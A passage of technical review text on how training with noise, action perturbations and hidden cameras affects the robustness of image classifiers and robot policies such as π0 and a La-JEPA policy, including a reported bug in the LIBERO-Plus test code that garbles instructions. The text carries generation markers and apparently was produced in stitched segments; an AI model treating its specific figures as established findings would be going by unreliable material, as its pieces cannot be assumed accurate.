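### Robustness to other kinds of damage

Ford and colleagues found that an image classifier trained on noise became worse at recognising photographs under fog and low contrast. Noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, while fog and low contrast change large areas smoothly. A network that learns to average over small details may depend more on the broad differences in brightness that fog weakens.

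The random mix tested by Guo and colleagues produced a similar pattern in the robot policy π0. Its success rose by 13 points under noise and 34 with faulty pixels, but fell by 8 with altered colours and 5 under changed lighting. This only partly confirms the pattern, because the mix contained other perturbations besides noise. Success also fell by 12 points when irrelevant objects stood on the table, so the training may have harmed the policy more generally. The full RobustVLA method improved all of these results, which shows that a policy can become more robust to noise without getting worse under altered colours or lighting.

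Training can also help against damage that the policy has never seen. When Guo and colleagues disturbed the actions but not the images during training, π0's success with faulty pixels rose from 21% to 41%. They suggest that the policy had learned to correct the wrong movements that bad images cause. The same training lowered success with altered colours by 8 points and with shifted images by 11, but did not measurably lower it with clean images.

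Hiding whole cameras during training, the idea behind Sensor Dropout, also seems to help when no camera fails. *La-JEPA* describes a small policy that learns to predict features of future images along with its actions. Training it with cameras hidden at random raised its success rate on *LIBERO-Plus* by 4 points, although those tests never switch a camera off. Runs that differed only in random seed varied by 0.4 points, so the gain is probably real. The policy may have learned to rely less on any single view, which would help whenever one view is harder to use than the other. The complete policy succeeded in 97.9% of clean LIBERO episodes.

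The policy's image features mattered more than hiding cameras did. *La-JEPA* uses an image encoder pretrained to predict missing parts of videos. Replacing its features with those of a network trained to compress and reproduce images lowered success by 10.7 points on *LIBERO-Plus*, but by only 1.4 on clean LIBERO. Altering the training images added 13 points on *LIBERO-Plus*.

*La-JEPA* also reports that the released *LIBERO-Plus* test code mistakenly adds the perturbation settings to the text of most instructions, so many tests of image damage also damage the instruction. Correcting the text raised one model's score from 51.5% to 70.8% and left another's unchanged. If *LIBERO-Plus* used the same code in its original experiments, some of the failures it attributes to lighting or blur may have come from garbled instructions. The 4-point gain from hiding cameras was probably measured with the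 faulty text too. The policy scored 79.5% in that experiment, close to its average of 80.0% with the faulty instructions and well below the 86.3% with corrected ones.
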